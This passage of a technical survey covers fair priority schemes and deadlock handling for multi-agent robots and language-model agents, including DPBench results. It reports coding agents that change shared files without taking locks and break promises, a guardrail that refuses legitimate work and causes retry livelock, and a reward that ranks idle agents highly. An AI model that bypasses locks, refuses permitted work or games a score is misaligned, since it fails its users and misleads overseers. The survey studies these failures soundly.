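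*Exact Polynomial Time Algorithm for the Response Time Analysis of Harmonic Tasks* (2019) gives a version of the equation that also allows for jobs that start late, for example because sensor data is delayed. It adds monitor $j$'s longest possible delay to $R_i$ before dividing by $T_j$. If the collision monitor can start up to 12 ms late, the battery monitor's limit rises from 90 to 98 ms. *Limited Preemption of the 3-Phase Task Model using Preemption Thresholds* (2025) extends the analysis to jobs that only sufficiently important jobs may interrupt.

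Like the locking protocols, this analysis was developed for computing jobs and applies directly to monitors on one computer, but it requires a known upper limit on every monitor's run time. The Carnegie Mellon monitors that call a solver in flight have no such limit, so the equation cannot show that the monitors ranked below them will run in time.

### Why a fixed order fails between agents

Many planners for groups of robots rank the robots in a fixed order. The highest-ranked robot plans its path first, and every later robot must treat that path as a moving obstacle. *The Combined Problem of Online Task Assignment and Lifelong Path Finding* points out that a low-ranked robot may then have no path at all, especially if robots must turn on the spot before driving off.

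A robot that finds a path each time can still fail to arrive. Suppose Blue needs five clear steps to cross a yard, and a higher-ranked robot cuts across its path every four steps. Each time, Blue's monitor sends it on a short, safe detour that loops back to where it started, so Blue never gets across. Tasks can starve in the same way, and *Prioritized Planning for Continuous-time Lifelong Multi-agent Pathfinding* (2025) warns designers to consider this when choosing task priorities.

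### Monitors that drop in rank after each trip

Raju and colleagues designed their onboard monitors, called enforcers, to prevent these endless detours. Their agents move between the points of a graph, one link per time step, and the usual safety rule is that no two agents may occupy the same point. Agents that are close together, or connected through a chain of close neighbours, form a communication group and tell each other where they plan to be over the next $\ell$ steps, where $\ell$ is called the look-ahead.

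If two planned paths collide, the enforcers act in order of rank, lowest first:

1. The lowest-ranked agent in the conflict looks for a new path. Its enforcer makes a copy of the graph for every future time step, blocks the points that higher-ranked agents will occupy at that step, and searches for a route to the destination that is at most $k$ steps longer than the shortest one.
2. If there is no such route, the agent takes any single step that keeps it safe.
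3. If there is no safe step either, the enforcer finds the shortest way to an empty point, even through other agents, and every agent along it moves one step forward. This is similar to the pushing in Priority Inheritance with Backtracking. It can't move the highest-ranked agent.
4. The agent tells the group its new path. If a collision remains, the next-lowest agent replans.

In one of the paper's examples, three agents would reach the same point at the same time. The two lower-ranked agents change their paths, and the highest-ranked one drives on as planned.

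To change the ranking, each agent keeps a flag for every other agent, and all flags start at 0. When an agent reaches its destination, it sets its flag to 1 for every agent it communicated with on that trip. In any pair, the agent whose flag is 1 ranks below the one whose flag is 0. Once both flags are 1, the agents reset them to 0 and return to their original order.

Suppose the original order is Red, Amber, Blue and all three are in contact. When Red arrives, it drops below the others, and the order becomes Amber, Blue, Red. When Amber arrives, it drops below Blue. Red and Amber have now each arrived once, so they reset their flags and Red ranks above Amber again. Blue is now at the top, followed by Red and then Amber.

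The proof of progress starts with the highest-ranked agent. Nobody can change its path, so it reaches its destination and drops in rank. Every other agent moves up as those above it arrive. Raju and colleagues calculate that an agent may have been pushed as far as $|U|\ell$ steps from its destination, where $|U|$ is the number of agents. The lowest-ranked agent may have to wait for $|U|-1$ others to cover that distance before it can do so itself, which gives

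$$(|U|-1)\,|U|\,\ell + |U|\,\ell = |U|^2\,\ell$$

steps at most. For five agents with a look-ahead of 10, the limit is $4 \times 50 + 50 = 250$ steps. The introduction to the paper calls the maximum deviation linear in the number of agents, but this bound is quadratic, so ten times as many agents can take a hundred times as long.

The enforcers divide a long journey into blocks of $\ell$ steps and treat the end of each block as a destination, so the bound covers only one block at a time. A 100-step journey with a look-ahead of 10 has ten blocks, so with five agents the limit for the whole journey is 2,500 steps. The agent also drops in rank at the end of every block, even though it hasn't delivered anything yet.

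### Conditions on the floor, the radio and the agents

The proof assumes that the floor stays connected if any single link closes and that every robot can wait where it is. Dead-end aisles break the connectivity condition, as they do for Priority Inheritance with Backtracking. The proof also assumes enough free space for a central monitor with full control to keep the group safe.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, call the method's requirements "strong assumptions", naming predictable movement and immediate communication. The range of communication also matters, because two robots driving towards each other get two points closer on every step. If they make contact ten points apart, they have only five steps to exchange plans and change course.

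All agents also have to follow the ranking. Only an agent itself can change its flags, so one that arrives but never reports it keeps its high rank indefinitely. A robot that breaks down also keeps its rank, because it never arrives.

### A loop in the ranking

The flags can produce a ranking with a loop, a case the proof does not cover. Suppose the original order is again Red, Amber, Blue. Red meets only Blue on its way, reaches its destination and drops below Blue. It has not met Amber, so it still ranks above Amber, and Amber still ranks above Blue. If all three now meet, Red gives way to Blue, Blue to Amber, and Amber to Red. No agent has the highest rank, so none has a path that the others must avoid, and the bound no longer follows.

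The loop can form even when all three robots stay in contact. If they arrive in the order Red, Blue, Red, Amber, the flags end up in the same arrangement. Raju and colleagues prove that the flags alone cannot form a loop of this kind, but they then use the original order to settle ties, and the flags and that order together can form one.

The ranking can be repaired by having each agent record the time step of its last arrival. The agent whose last arrival was earliest goes first, and identity numbers settle ties. The ranking cannot contain a loop because all agents compare the same numbers. An agent's number stays the same until it arrives, and any agent ahead of it moves behind it after arriving. At most $|U|-1$ arrivals can therefore come before its turn, as the original proof requires. The agents need a shared clock, but the model already assumes that they move in synchronized time steps.

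### Tests with 50 agents

Raju and colleagues simulated up to 60 agents with random paths. With 50 agents on a 50 by 50 grid and a look-ahead of 10, the enforcers took 1.67 seconds in total to resolve a collision in the best case and 83.5 seconds in the worst, when all the agents interfere with each other and must replan one after another. If each step lasts a second, the agents would reach the collision long before the enforcers had finished in the worst case. The researchers wrote the program in Python and ran it on an ordinary processor, so a faster computer would help.

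A central monitor computed in advance would be much harder to build. Raju and colleagues could not compute one for more than four agents on a 5 by 5 grid. For 30 agents on the large grid, a central monitor would have to cover about $10^{282}$ states, whereas each enforcer searches a graph of 450 points.

These results measure only computing time. They do not include how long the agents waited or how far they detoured, so they do not show how close a typical delay comes to the bound. In a separate simulation, nine agents filled a three-by-three square, and the one in the middle had to get out. When it reached the highest rank, the agents in its way moved aside and it got free.

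### Ageing

Ageing raises a party's priority the longer it waits. Suppose a robot of rank 3 reaches aisle X every 10 seconds and stays inside for 10 seconds, so that a new one drives up just as the last one leaves. Blue, which has rank 1, arrives at time 0, just after one of them has entered. Under a fixed ranking, it never gets in. If every waiting robot gains one point per 30 seconds, Blue's score gradually catches up:

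| Time (s) | Blue's score | Score of the robot that has just arrived | Enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.33 | 3 | New robot |
| 30 | 2.00 | 3 | New robot |
| 60 | 3.00 | 3 | New robot, on the tie-break |
| 70 | 3.33 | 3 | Blue |

In general, if a robot of rank $p$ gains $a$ points per second, a robot of rank $P$ can overtake it only by arriving within

$$\frac{P-p}{a}$$

seconds of it, which here is 60 seconds. Only a limited number of robots can arrive in that time, so the wait is finite as long as each of them leaves the aisle again.

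All waiting robots gain points at the same rate, so their order never changes while they wait. In effect, the robots go in order of arrival, except that rank 3 has a 60-second head start over rank 1. They only need to share their ranks and arrival times, which avoids the problem of outdated urgency scores. The token counts in *Rules of the Road* are another form of ageing.

Ageing can still fail if other agents can book ahead. *Enforcing Liveness in Autonomous Traffic Management* (Au, Shahidi and Stone, 2011) studies a junction where self-driving cars reserve space and time before they arrive. If the junction handles requests in the order it receives them, a car on a side road may always find that cars on the main road have already reserved the space it needs.

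Their remedy is to collect requests and process them in batches, in order of the score

$$f(\text{wait}) = a \times \text{wait}^{\,b}.$$

Every car has the same positive constants $a$ and $b$, so the car that has waited longest always scores highest, whatever their values. But even the highest-scoring car in each batch could repeatedly be blocked by reservations from earlier batches. Au and colleagues therefore add a lock: once a car's score passes a threshold, the junction grants no new reservations that cross that car's path until the car has its own reservation. The constants affect only how soon the lock takes effect.

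Au (2011) proves in an appendix, also called *Enforcing Liveness in Autonomous Traffic Management*, that every car then eventually gets through, because only a finite number of cars can have a higher score than a given locked car and each batch lets at least one locked car through. The proof requires every car, including those in front, to repeat its request after a refusal, and it doesn't limit how long a car may wait. The proof is about reservations for cars, so a designer applying it to monitored robots has to make sure a monitor's emergency stop doesn't invalidate a reservation.

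A fair junction does not guarantee a fair journey, because cars can still block each other between junctions. Au and colleagues prove that every car reaches its destination if the following conditions hold:

- Every car keeps to a finite route.
- A car that keeps asking for a free space eventually gets permission to enter it.
- A car that keeps competing for a space eventually wins.
- The cars never form a ring in which each wants the next one's place.

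Ageing can provide the permission and the win, but the designer still needs one of the methods for preventing circular waits.

### Credits for detours

Waiting time is a poor measure of neglect for a robot that keeps driving round others, because it may never wait at all. Riehl, Schlapbach and colleagues (2026), in *Karma Mechanisms for Decentralised, Cooperative Multi Agent Path Finding*, count the cost of detours instead. When two robots' paths conflict, each works out how many extra steps it would need to avoid the other. The robot with the lower value of

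$$\Delta + \tau k$$

changes its path, where $\Delta$ is the number of extra steps, $k$ the robot's credit balance and $\tau$ a weight that the designer chooses. That robot then gains $\Delta$ credits, and the other loses the same number.

Suppose a detour costs Red 3 steps and Blue 2, both start with no credits, and $\tau$ is 0.5. Blue takes the detour and gains 2 credits, while Red loses 2. If the same conflict happens again, Blue's value is $2 + 1 = 3$ and Red's is $3 - 1 = 2$, so Red takes the detour. Without credits, Blue would have taken it every time.

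Riehl and colleagues tested the method on simulated warehouse grids of up to 15 by 15 cells. Average delivery times were about the same as with other ways of negotiating, but they varied less between deliveries. With large values of $\tau$, deliveries took longer because robots made long detours to even out their balances. The method has no proven limit on how long a robot can take. Each robot's balance returns to zero when it picks up a new load, so a robot that was unlucky on one delivery has no advantage on the next.

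### Emergencies and routine work

Rotation and ageing can both put routine work ahead of an emergency. Under the enforcers' rotation rules, a medical robot that has just made a delivery has the lowest rank, even if its next patient is dying. With five agents and a look-ahead of 10, the robot might take 250 steps to cover the first ten steps of its route. Under ageing, once a robot carrying office supplies has waited long enough, it goes ahead of a newly arrived medical robot.

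This objection is right about a single ranking for all kinds of work. The designer can avoid the problem by putting every emergency before every routine job and rotating priority only among robots in the same class. With ageing, the equivalent is to cap a routine job's score below that of any emergency. The ranking still has no loops, because the agents compare class first and then a single number.

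Routine robots can now starve if emergencies never stop, so the guarantee depends on how often emergencies occur. The response-time equation can give a limit here too, although its origin is in computing jobs. Suppose five routine robots take turns in an aisle for 20 seconds each, and an emergency needs the aisle for 40 seconds at most once every 200 seconds. The last routine robot waits for four others and then takes its own turn, which makes 100 seconds without emergencies. With them, the longest time is

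$$R = 100 + \left\lceil \frac{R}{200} \right\rceil 40 = 140 \text{ seconds}.$$

If an emergency arrives every 40 seconds, robots on routine tasks never get a turn. Agents that exaggerate their urgency can starve the rest in the same way, so someone has to check which agents enter the emergency class.

In *FACA* (Singh and Chandra, 2025), a language model on each robot decides urgency. Robots that are about to collide discuss their missions and agree on who goes first. In one example, a robot carrying a patient and a robot carrying equipment for emergency surgery both have top priority, and the one further from the hospital gives way. The method assumes that robots report honestly. It also counts an outcome as fair if the higher-priority robot arrives first, which does not protect a surveillance robot that gives way every time.

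Several monitors on one agent should also be divided into classes. A drone's collision monitor should not take turns with its battery monitor, because the drone could hit something during the battery monitor's turn. But the battery monitor needs enough processor time to detect a low charge while there is still time to act on it.

### Multi-agent shields

A shield is a safety monitor that software generates automatically from a formal safety rule. *Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems* (Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) describes how to generate one shield for a whole group of agents. If two drones are about to enter the same charging station, the shield has to correct at least one of them. The designer can set a cost for correcting each drone, and the shield makes the correction with the lowest cost. These costs act as a fixed ranking, so the drone with the lower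 cost may have to give way every time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also define a fair shield. If there are infinitely many occasions on which the shield could solve the problem either with or without correcting a particular agent, it must leave that agent uncorrected on infinitely many of them. The definition rules out starvation by correction, but it sets no time limit, so a fair shield could correct the same drone a million times in a row. Even an uncorrected drone may fail to arrive for other reasons. The researchers give a method for generating fair shields but tested only cost-minimising ones, which took up to 3.7 hours to generate for three drones.

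Brorholt and colleagues give each agent its own shield and use a fixed order to divide responsibility between them. In a line of cars, each shield keeps its car a safe distance from the one ahead and relies on the car behind to do the same. Individual shields are much quicker to generate than a central shield. In one test, they took 3 seconds, while a central shield for three cars took 78 minutes. The cars do not need to communicate, but the guarantee covers only safety.

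*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) removes the fixed order. Each agent commits to how it will behave, and a program checks that the commitments together keep the group safe. Suppose two robots can each go or wait, and the only unsafe combination is that both go. If each robot's shield has to account for anything the other robot might do, both robots must always wait. If robot 2 commits to waiting, robot 1 can go.

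That promise lets robot 1 move but can starve robot 2. A learning program chooses between sets of promises by the group's total reward, so it may never give robot 2 a turn if the reward is highest when robot 1 goes. A designer who wants both robots to arrive could offer only promises that make them alternate, for example by letting one go on even time steps and the other on odd ones.

Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured how much progress different shields allow. Two agents moved at random on a 4 by 4 grid with nine obstacles, and each had to reach a target:

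| Shield | Runs with a collision | Runs in which both agents reached their targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 27.3% |
| Strict | 0% | 5.1% |
| Permissive | 0% | 92.9% |

Both shields prevented every collision, but the strict one often stopped the agents from moving. The permissive shield depends on what the agents can see. When they could see nothing around them, it could not offer a safe action in 32.5 per cent of runs, and both agents reached their targets in only 29.5 per cent.

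*Follow the STARs* (2025) includes liveness requirements in the shield. Its shields change how likely an agent is to choose each action, but stay close to the agent's original behaviour. A liveness requirement can always be met later, so over any limited period an agent can behave almost as it would without the shield. A designer who needs a robot to arrive by a certain time therefore still has to set a deadline.

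A central planner can also compare the outcomes for all agents before any of them moves. *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (2026) generates every feasible set of collision-free paths and discards those that fail its fairness tests, one of which gives priority to the worst-off agents. Riehl and colleagues note that the planning method this search builds on can take exponentially longer as agents and conflicts increase. The approach is therefore better suited to small groups that can plan before they set off than to monitors that have to react on the move.

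## Testing whether language-model agents keep to the rule

The proofs for rotating flags, forks and ordered claims cover only agents that follow the protocol. If an ordinary program controls a robot, the designer can write the ranking into the program's code. A language-model agent chooses its actions by generating text, and it usually receives the rule in its prompt, the written instructions for its task. The agent may misapply or ignore the rule, so the designer has to test how often it complies.

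### DPBench

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) turns the dining philosophers problem into such a test. Five copies of one model sit round a table with five forks. At each of 30 time steps, a copy can take its left fork, take its right fork, put down what it holds or wait. A copy with both forks at the end of a step eats and releases the forks. In the simultaneous version, all five choose before seeing what the others do. In the sequential version, they take turns, and each sees the result of the previous move.

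An episode counts as a deadlock once all five forks are in use and nobody has two, even though a philosopher could still put its fork down. Standoffs that last until time runs out also count. The table gives the share of episodes that deadlocked, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Episodes per version | Simultaneous moves | Sequential moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0% (0–16.1) |
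| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Random moves | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) |

With simultaneous moves, every model deadlocked more often than random play, although the intervals for GPT-5.2 and random play overlap. Copies of one model with the same prompt tend to reach for the same side at the same moment, while random moves rarely match. The intervals are too wide to rank most of the models.

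Taking turns removes the symmetry, and three of the five models then avoided deadlock completely. Most of Claude's failures were standoffs that ran out of time. In those episodes it chose to wait in about 36 per cent of its moves, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini in deadlock-free episodes. But agents could avoid deadlock and still eat little, as in Gemini's sequential episodes, where the whole table ate fewer than two meals on average.

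### Why the built-in priority rule did not help

DPBench already uses a fixed priority rule: if two philosophers reach for the same fork in the same step, the one with the lower number gets it. In the typical deadlock, however, all five take their left fork at once, so each fork has only one claimant and the rule never applies. One step later, everyone needs a fork that a neighbour is holding, and the ranking cannot help, as with Red and Blue in the two aisles.

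The same ranking can starve philosophers once the deadlocks are gone. One prompt in the study tells even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork first, and the loser waits without holding a fork, so a circular wait cannot form. Five seats give two such pairs. Whenever the fork that a pair both take first is free, neither holds a fork, so both ask for it and the lower number wins. If everyone follows the prompt exactly and asks as soon as the fork is free, two of the five philosophers, the higher-numbered one in each pair, never eat.

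### Messages and instructions

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed what the agents could read, while still using Gemini 2.5 Flash and simultaneous moves. A fairness score of 1 means that all the philosophers ate equally often.

| Condition | Deadlock | Meals per time step | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, no messages | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 | 0.830 |
| Prompt that states no goal | 100% (83.9–100) | 0 | 1.000 |
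| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.141 | 0.882 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.557 | 0.692 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.532 | 0.641 |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours' moves | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.585 | 0.623 |
| Prompt to wait now and then before reaching | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.275 | 0.512 |
| Prompt with the odd and even rule | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.733 | 0.409 |

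One round of sharing plans probably fails because all five agents read the plans at the same time and must then act before they can settle who will change theirs. Three rounds give them that chance but need four to five times as many model calls. Showing the agents a record of past steps made no detectable difference.

In the three-round condition, Gemini did what it had said it would do 76.2 per cent of the time. If five agents each kept their word at that rate, independently of each other, all five would do so in only about a quarter of the steps, since $0.762^5 \approx 0.26$. Agents at the dining table can still avoid deadlock when some of them break their word, because one free fork is enough to prevent it. Two robots that have agreed on who enters an aisle must both keep to the agreement.

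With five philosophers, the odd and even rule produced the most meals of any condition, but it also had the lowest fairness score in the study, which fits the starvation argument. A designer who looked only at deadlocks and meals would have judged it the best.

Gemini's deadlock rate also fell, to 10 per cent (3.5–25.6), when the table was enlarged to ten philosophers. The rate under random play fell to zero, so the improvement is probably because a larger group is less likely to all hold a single fork at the same time, and is little evidence of better coordination.

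### High reward without a meal

A later experiment shows how a badly chosen score can hide a lack of progress. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, the philosophers take turns in a random order for five rounds. Picking up each fork takes a turn and so does eating, so nobody has time for more than one meal. The score for an episode is

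$$r = n + 0.5m - 0.3v - 0.1w,$$

where $n$ is 1 if the episode ends without deadlock and 0 otherwise, $m$ is the number of meals divided by the number of turns, $v$ is the variance of the philosophers' meal counts, and $w$ is the share of actions spent waiting. Each row below covers 30 episodes with five philosophers.

| Model | Deadlock | Meals per episode | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.0% | 2.6 | 0.866 |
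| Grok 4.2 | 10.0% | 1.9 | 0.848 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 16.7% | 0 | 0.827 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0% | 2.2 | 0.676 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 1.4 | 0.454 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.7% | 0.5 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 90.0% | 0.2 | 0.092 |

Mistral-Small ranked third even though its philosophers never ate, and with ten or fifteen philosophers it had the highest reward of any model. The software could not read any of the commands from a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so that model's philosophers never picked up a fork and it scored a perfect 1.0 in every condition.

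The formula even penalizes the first few meals. If one of the five philosophers eats once, the meal adds $0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{25} = 0.02$ to the score, but the variance rises to 0.16, which subtracts 0.048. The score stays lower than if no one had eaten until a fourth philosopher has eaten, and no model averaged more than 2.6 meals.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari also trained Qwen3-14B on this reward. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts and makes the model more likely to repeat the higher-scoring ones. Training ran for 16 steps of six episodes each. The reward peaked at the ninth step and then fell. The final version deadlocked slightly more often than the original and ate less, but the difference in reward was not statistically significant. One short run does not show that such training fails in general, or that the flawed reward caused the result.

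### Choosing what to measure

Each simple measure has a failure that it cannot detect:

- **Deadlock rate:** agents that do nothing get a perfect score.
- **Completed tasks:** the total can be high while some agents never finish anything.
- **Fairness:** the score is perfect if nobody gets anything, as with the prompt that states no goal.

A designer should therefore report all three separately, along with the longest time any one agent waited. It also helps to count how often agents gave way when the rule required it, because a group can avoid deadlock by luck while its members ignore the rule. The results are easier to interpret alongside two baselines, one that moves at random and a short program that follows the rule exactly.

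The number of episodes matters as much as the measure. Twenty episodes without a deadlock still leave room for a true rate of up to 16 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below $p$, a designer needs $n$ independent episodes without a single deadlock, where

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05.$$

For a limit of 1 per cent, that means 299 episodes.

Both experiments are about claims on resources. None of the philosophers has a safety monitor that can overrule it, so the results do not show how a model behaves when a monitor keeps blocking its moves. The tests of prompts and repeated messages used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, the philosophers at each table were all copies of one model, and developers have released newer models since. GPT-5.4 deadlocked in more than half of the turn-taking episodes, while the older GPT-5.2 never did in the sequential version of DPBench. The prompts, turn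 orders and time limits differed, so this doesn't mean the newer model is worse, but passing in one set-up is weak evidence that a model will pass in another. A designer needs to test the actual model with the actual prompt, and repeat the test whenever either changes.

### Guardrails that stop each other's work

Developers often call a safety monitor on a language-model agent a guardrail. A team of agents may have several guardrails, written by different people. *MAS-Guard* (2026) uses the term "enforcement fragmentation" for the difficulty of applying one policy across them. Its single framework for the whole team cut the success rate of attacks by 71.5 to 86.3 per cent, and the agents could still do legitimate tasks. Those figures do not measure how often one guardrail forbids what another requires.

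Nakatsu and Wang (2026), in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, deliberately created a conflict of this kind. A team of Gemini agents tries to arrange a sales meeting with a simulated executive. The executive insists that they accept a confidentiality agreement through a link, but the team's rules forbid it. All 15 runs reached this standoff. In ten, software deleted the team's conversation history and sent a fixed message, and the executive agreed to a meeting every time. The other five runs had no such recovery step, and all of them failed.

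The contrast is weaker than it looks because the software ended those five runs as soon as it detected the standoff, so the agents had no chance to resolve it themselves. Nakatsu and Wang had also written the executive's acceptance rules, and they wrote the fixed message to satisfy them. The runs show that two reasonable rules can reliably produce a standoff, and that a prewritten message resolves it if the designer knows what the other side will accept.

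Even one overcautious guardrail can hold up a team of agents. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested a guardrail on the coding agent Claude Code. With the guardrail, the agent completed 35.0 per cent of tasks without any unsafe step, up from 21.7 per cent, but the guardrail refused legitimate work in 19.3 per cent of runs. If a legitimate job passed through three agents with guardrails like this, and their errors were independent, at least one would refuse it 47 per cent of the time.

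Automatic retries make this worse. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) cites a study in which a model trained to resist attacks refused a harmless step, the surrounding software retried it, and the same text triggered another refusal. Timeouts rose from 13 per cent to as much as 99 per cent. This is a single-agent livelock, and a test that counts only unsafe actions would miss it.

### Locks in shared code

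Teams of programming agents offer a more practical test, because agents that edit the same files need arbitration. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes an agent that replaced files in a shared folder with versions laid out differently. Locks should prevent this kind of conflict.

At the coding company Cursor, Wilson Lin first let agents manage the locks themselves. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that agents kept locks for too long, failed to release them, or changed the shared file without taking the lock. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that "more prompting didn't help". Cursor eventually had planning agents assign separate tasks to workers, each with its own copy of the code.

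Locks worked better when the agents could not bypass them. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that claimed tasks by adding a file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program git rejected the second claim, and that agent had to choose another. But when the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. The locks could not prevent this because there was only one task to claim. Carlini had to divide the job so that different agents worked on different files.

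Agents can deadlock even when their locks are reliable. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on ten tasks in which their work overlapped. Software gave each agent a lock on everything it read or changed, and the agent held each lock until it had finished its work. There were 0.81 deadlocks per trial on average. Agents tend to read widely before they start, so each soon holds a reading lock on something that the other needs to change. The software detected the deadlocks, undid one agent's work and restarted it. As a result, the pairs were only 4 per cent faster than if the agents had worked one after the other.

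### The case for enforcing the rule in software

A rule in a prompt influences what a model is likely to do, but software outside the model can enforce a rule by blocking an action, whatever the model generates. The design paper *Claim Plane* (2026) states the principle: "The model may propose; the control plane decides what authority actually exists." *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) compared the two approaches in 580 scenarios. A guardrail applied at execution scored 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points higher than instructions in the prompt, with false alarms in 0.5 per cent of cases.

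Software can also check for violations that no single agent can see. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that two agents may each stay within their permissions and still break a rule together. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a policy checker that accounts for dependencies between agents.

However, the check and the action have to happen together. Otherwise, when a budget has room for one more order, two agents can ask at the same time, both get permission, and both place an order. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) reproduced this with scripted purchases instead of language models. An existing policy engine let through an average of 71.6 purchases, of which 59.0 were valid. A system that tied each decision to its action let through an average of 70.6, all valid.

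When a conversation is planned in advance, software can determine who sends what to whom. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes a way to generate workflows that cannot deadlock, whatever the models write in their messages. The guarantee holds only if every model returns an answer.

Enforcement is only as good as the software's information about what each agent needs. In Nikolaev (2026), in *Claim Plane*, agents worked on 30 pairs of programming tasks, and a planning model had declared in advance which parts of the code each task would change. Each method had 90 runs:

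| Method | Both tasks succeeded | Agents worked one after the other |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 23.3% | 0% |
| Strict: any overlap in the declarations means taking turns | 50.0% | 96.7% |
| Selective: reserve only the definite changes | 22.2% | 40.0% |
| Always one after the other | 50.0% | 100% |

The strict version matched serial work because it rarely let agents work in parallel. It made them take turns even in 93.3 per cent of the runs whose tasks did not conflict. Priority ceilings have the same weakness in a warehouse where any robot may need any aisle. The selective version allowed more parallel work, but it stopped 46 of its 90 runs when an agent tried to edit something outside its declaration. In 45 of those, the planner had named the right file but the wrong part of it. Nikolaev concludes that the software needs a way to amend a declaration during the work. Without one,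 the rule behaves like deny-overrides, in that a single refusal ends the job.

A single gate can also become a bottleneck. Cursor at first made every change pass through one agent that checked and merged it. Hundreds of workers ended up waiting on it, so the company removed it and accepted a small, steady rate of errors. Accepting errors is reasonable for code that somebody will test later, but not for a collision rule.

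### The case for negotiation

Agents that talk to each other can handle needs that nobody declared in advance. In *AgentRoom* (2026), coding agents announce which files they are working on and post their status in a shared log. These announcements are only advisory, yet no run in the main comparison ended with contradictory changes. The paper attributes this to the announcements, because agents that worked in parallel and merged their results afterwards did worse with the same amount of computing. The three-round result in DPBench also supports negotiation.

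*CooperBench* (2026), the benchmark from which Nikolaev took the task pairs, is less encouraging. It finds that communication alone did not improve coordination between coding agents, which often broke their promises and failed to anticipate what their partners would do. Negotiation may work better at the dining table because there are only four possible moves and a neighbour can see at once whether an agent has kept its promise.

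Lyu and colleagues combine the two approaches. Software notifies an agent when another agent changes something it has read, and the notified agent's model decides whether its own work needs repair. Without a ranking, the repairs can go on forever. Suppose $x$ and $y$ both start at 8, agent A has to set $x$ to half of $y$, and agent B has to set $y$ to half of $x$. Each agent's change makes the other's result out of date, so both keep halving.

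The software therefore ranks the agents when they start and sends notifications only down the ranking. If A comes first, it sets $x$ to 4. The software notifies B, which sets $y$ to 2, and A receives no further notifications. The result is the same as if A had finished before B began. When changes arrive in the wrong order, the software undoes them and reapplies them in the right order. It holds back anything irreversible, such as a payment, until every higher-ranked agent has finished.

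This method was 1.4 times as fast as having the agents work one after the other. Lyu and colleagues prove that the outcome matches the ranking if agents make changes only through tools that the software tracks, and if each notified agent correctly judges what to repair. Software can enforce the first condition, but the second depends on the model, which misjudged a notification in 5 of 100 trials. That error rate may be acceptable for a file that somebody can correct later, but for a safety rule, the designer should let agents negotiate only over actions that the software already permits.

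## Detecting and clearing a standoff in operation

Schemes that prevent deadlock work only while their assumptions hold. A robot may break down in an aisle, or a car may meet another company's car that follows a different ranking. The designer also needs ways to detect that agents are stuck and to get them moving again.

### Loops, time limits and progress checks

If every agent reports which other agent it is waiting for, a central program can build the wait-for graph and search it for loops. A loop also shows which agents are involved, which helps in choosing a remedy. The search doesn't detect livelock or starvation, and it misses any wait that an agent doesn't report, such as when a robot has stopped for an object it can't identify.

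Outdated reports can make the program detect a loop that doesn't exist. Suppose Blue is in aisle Y, waiting for Red to leave aisle X. Red leaves, and Blue starts to drive across. Red then asks for Y and reports that it is waiting for Blue. If Blue's message that it has stopped waiting arrives late, the program has an arrow from each robot to the other and reports a deadlock, although Blue is about to free Y. To avoid this, the program can number the requests and ask both robots whether those same requests are still open, since in a real deadlock they will be.

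A simpler detector raises an alarm when an agent stands still for too long. It needs no messages, but it can't distinguish a deadlock from a red light or a long queue. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 stops a day, of which five are deadlocks, and one ordinary stop in 200 lasts more than a minute. A one-minute limit then produces about 50 false alarms a day, and only one alarm in 11 is real. A longer limit reduces the false alarms but leaves real deadlocks in place for longer. The detector also misses livelock, because every small movement resets its timer.

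A progress check measures how close the agent has come to its goal. Let $m(t)$ be the shortest remaining distance that the agent has reached by time $t$. The check raises an alarm if

$$m(t-T) - m(t) < \delta,$$

which means that the agent has improved on its best position by less than $\delta$ in the last $T$ seconds. Suppose a robot gets within 20 metres of its goal and then keeps driving one metre forwards and one metre back. It never stands still for long, but its best distance stays at 19 metres. With $T$ at 60 seconds and $\delta$ at 2 metres, the alarm comes after about a minute.

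This check gives false alarms when an agent makes a necessary detour or waits its turn in a queue. A robot that reverses 30 metres to let another pass is moving away from its goal, even though it is clearing the standoff. The designer can pause the check during such a manoeuvre and give the manoeuvre its own deadline.

| Method | Needs | Misses | Falsely reports |
|---|---|---|---|
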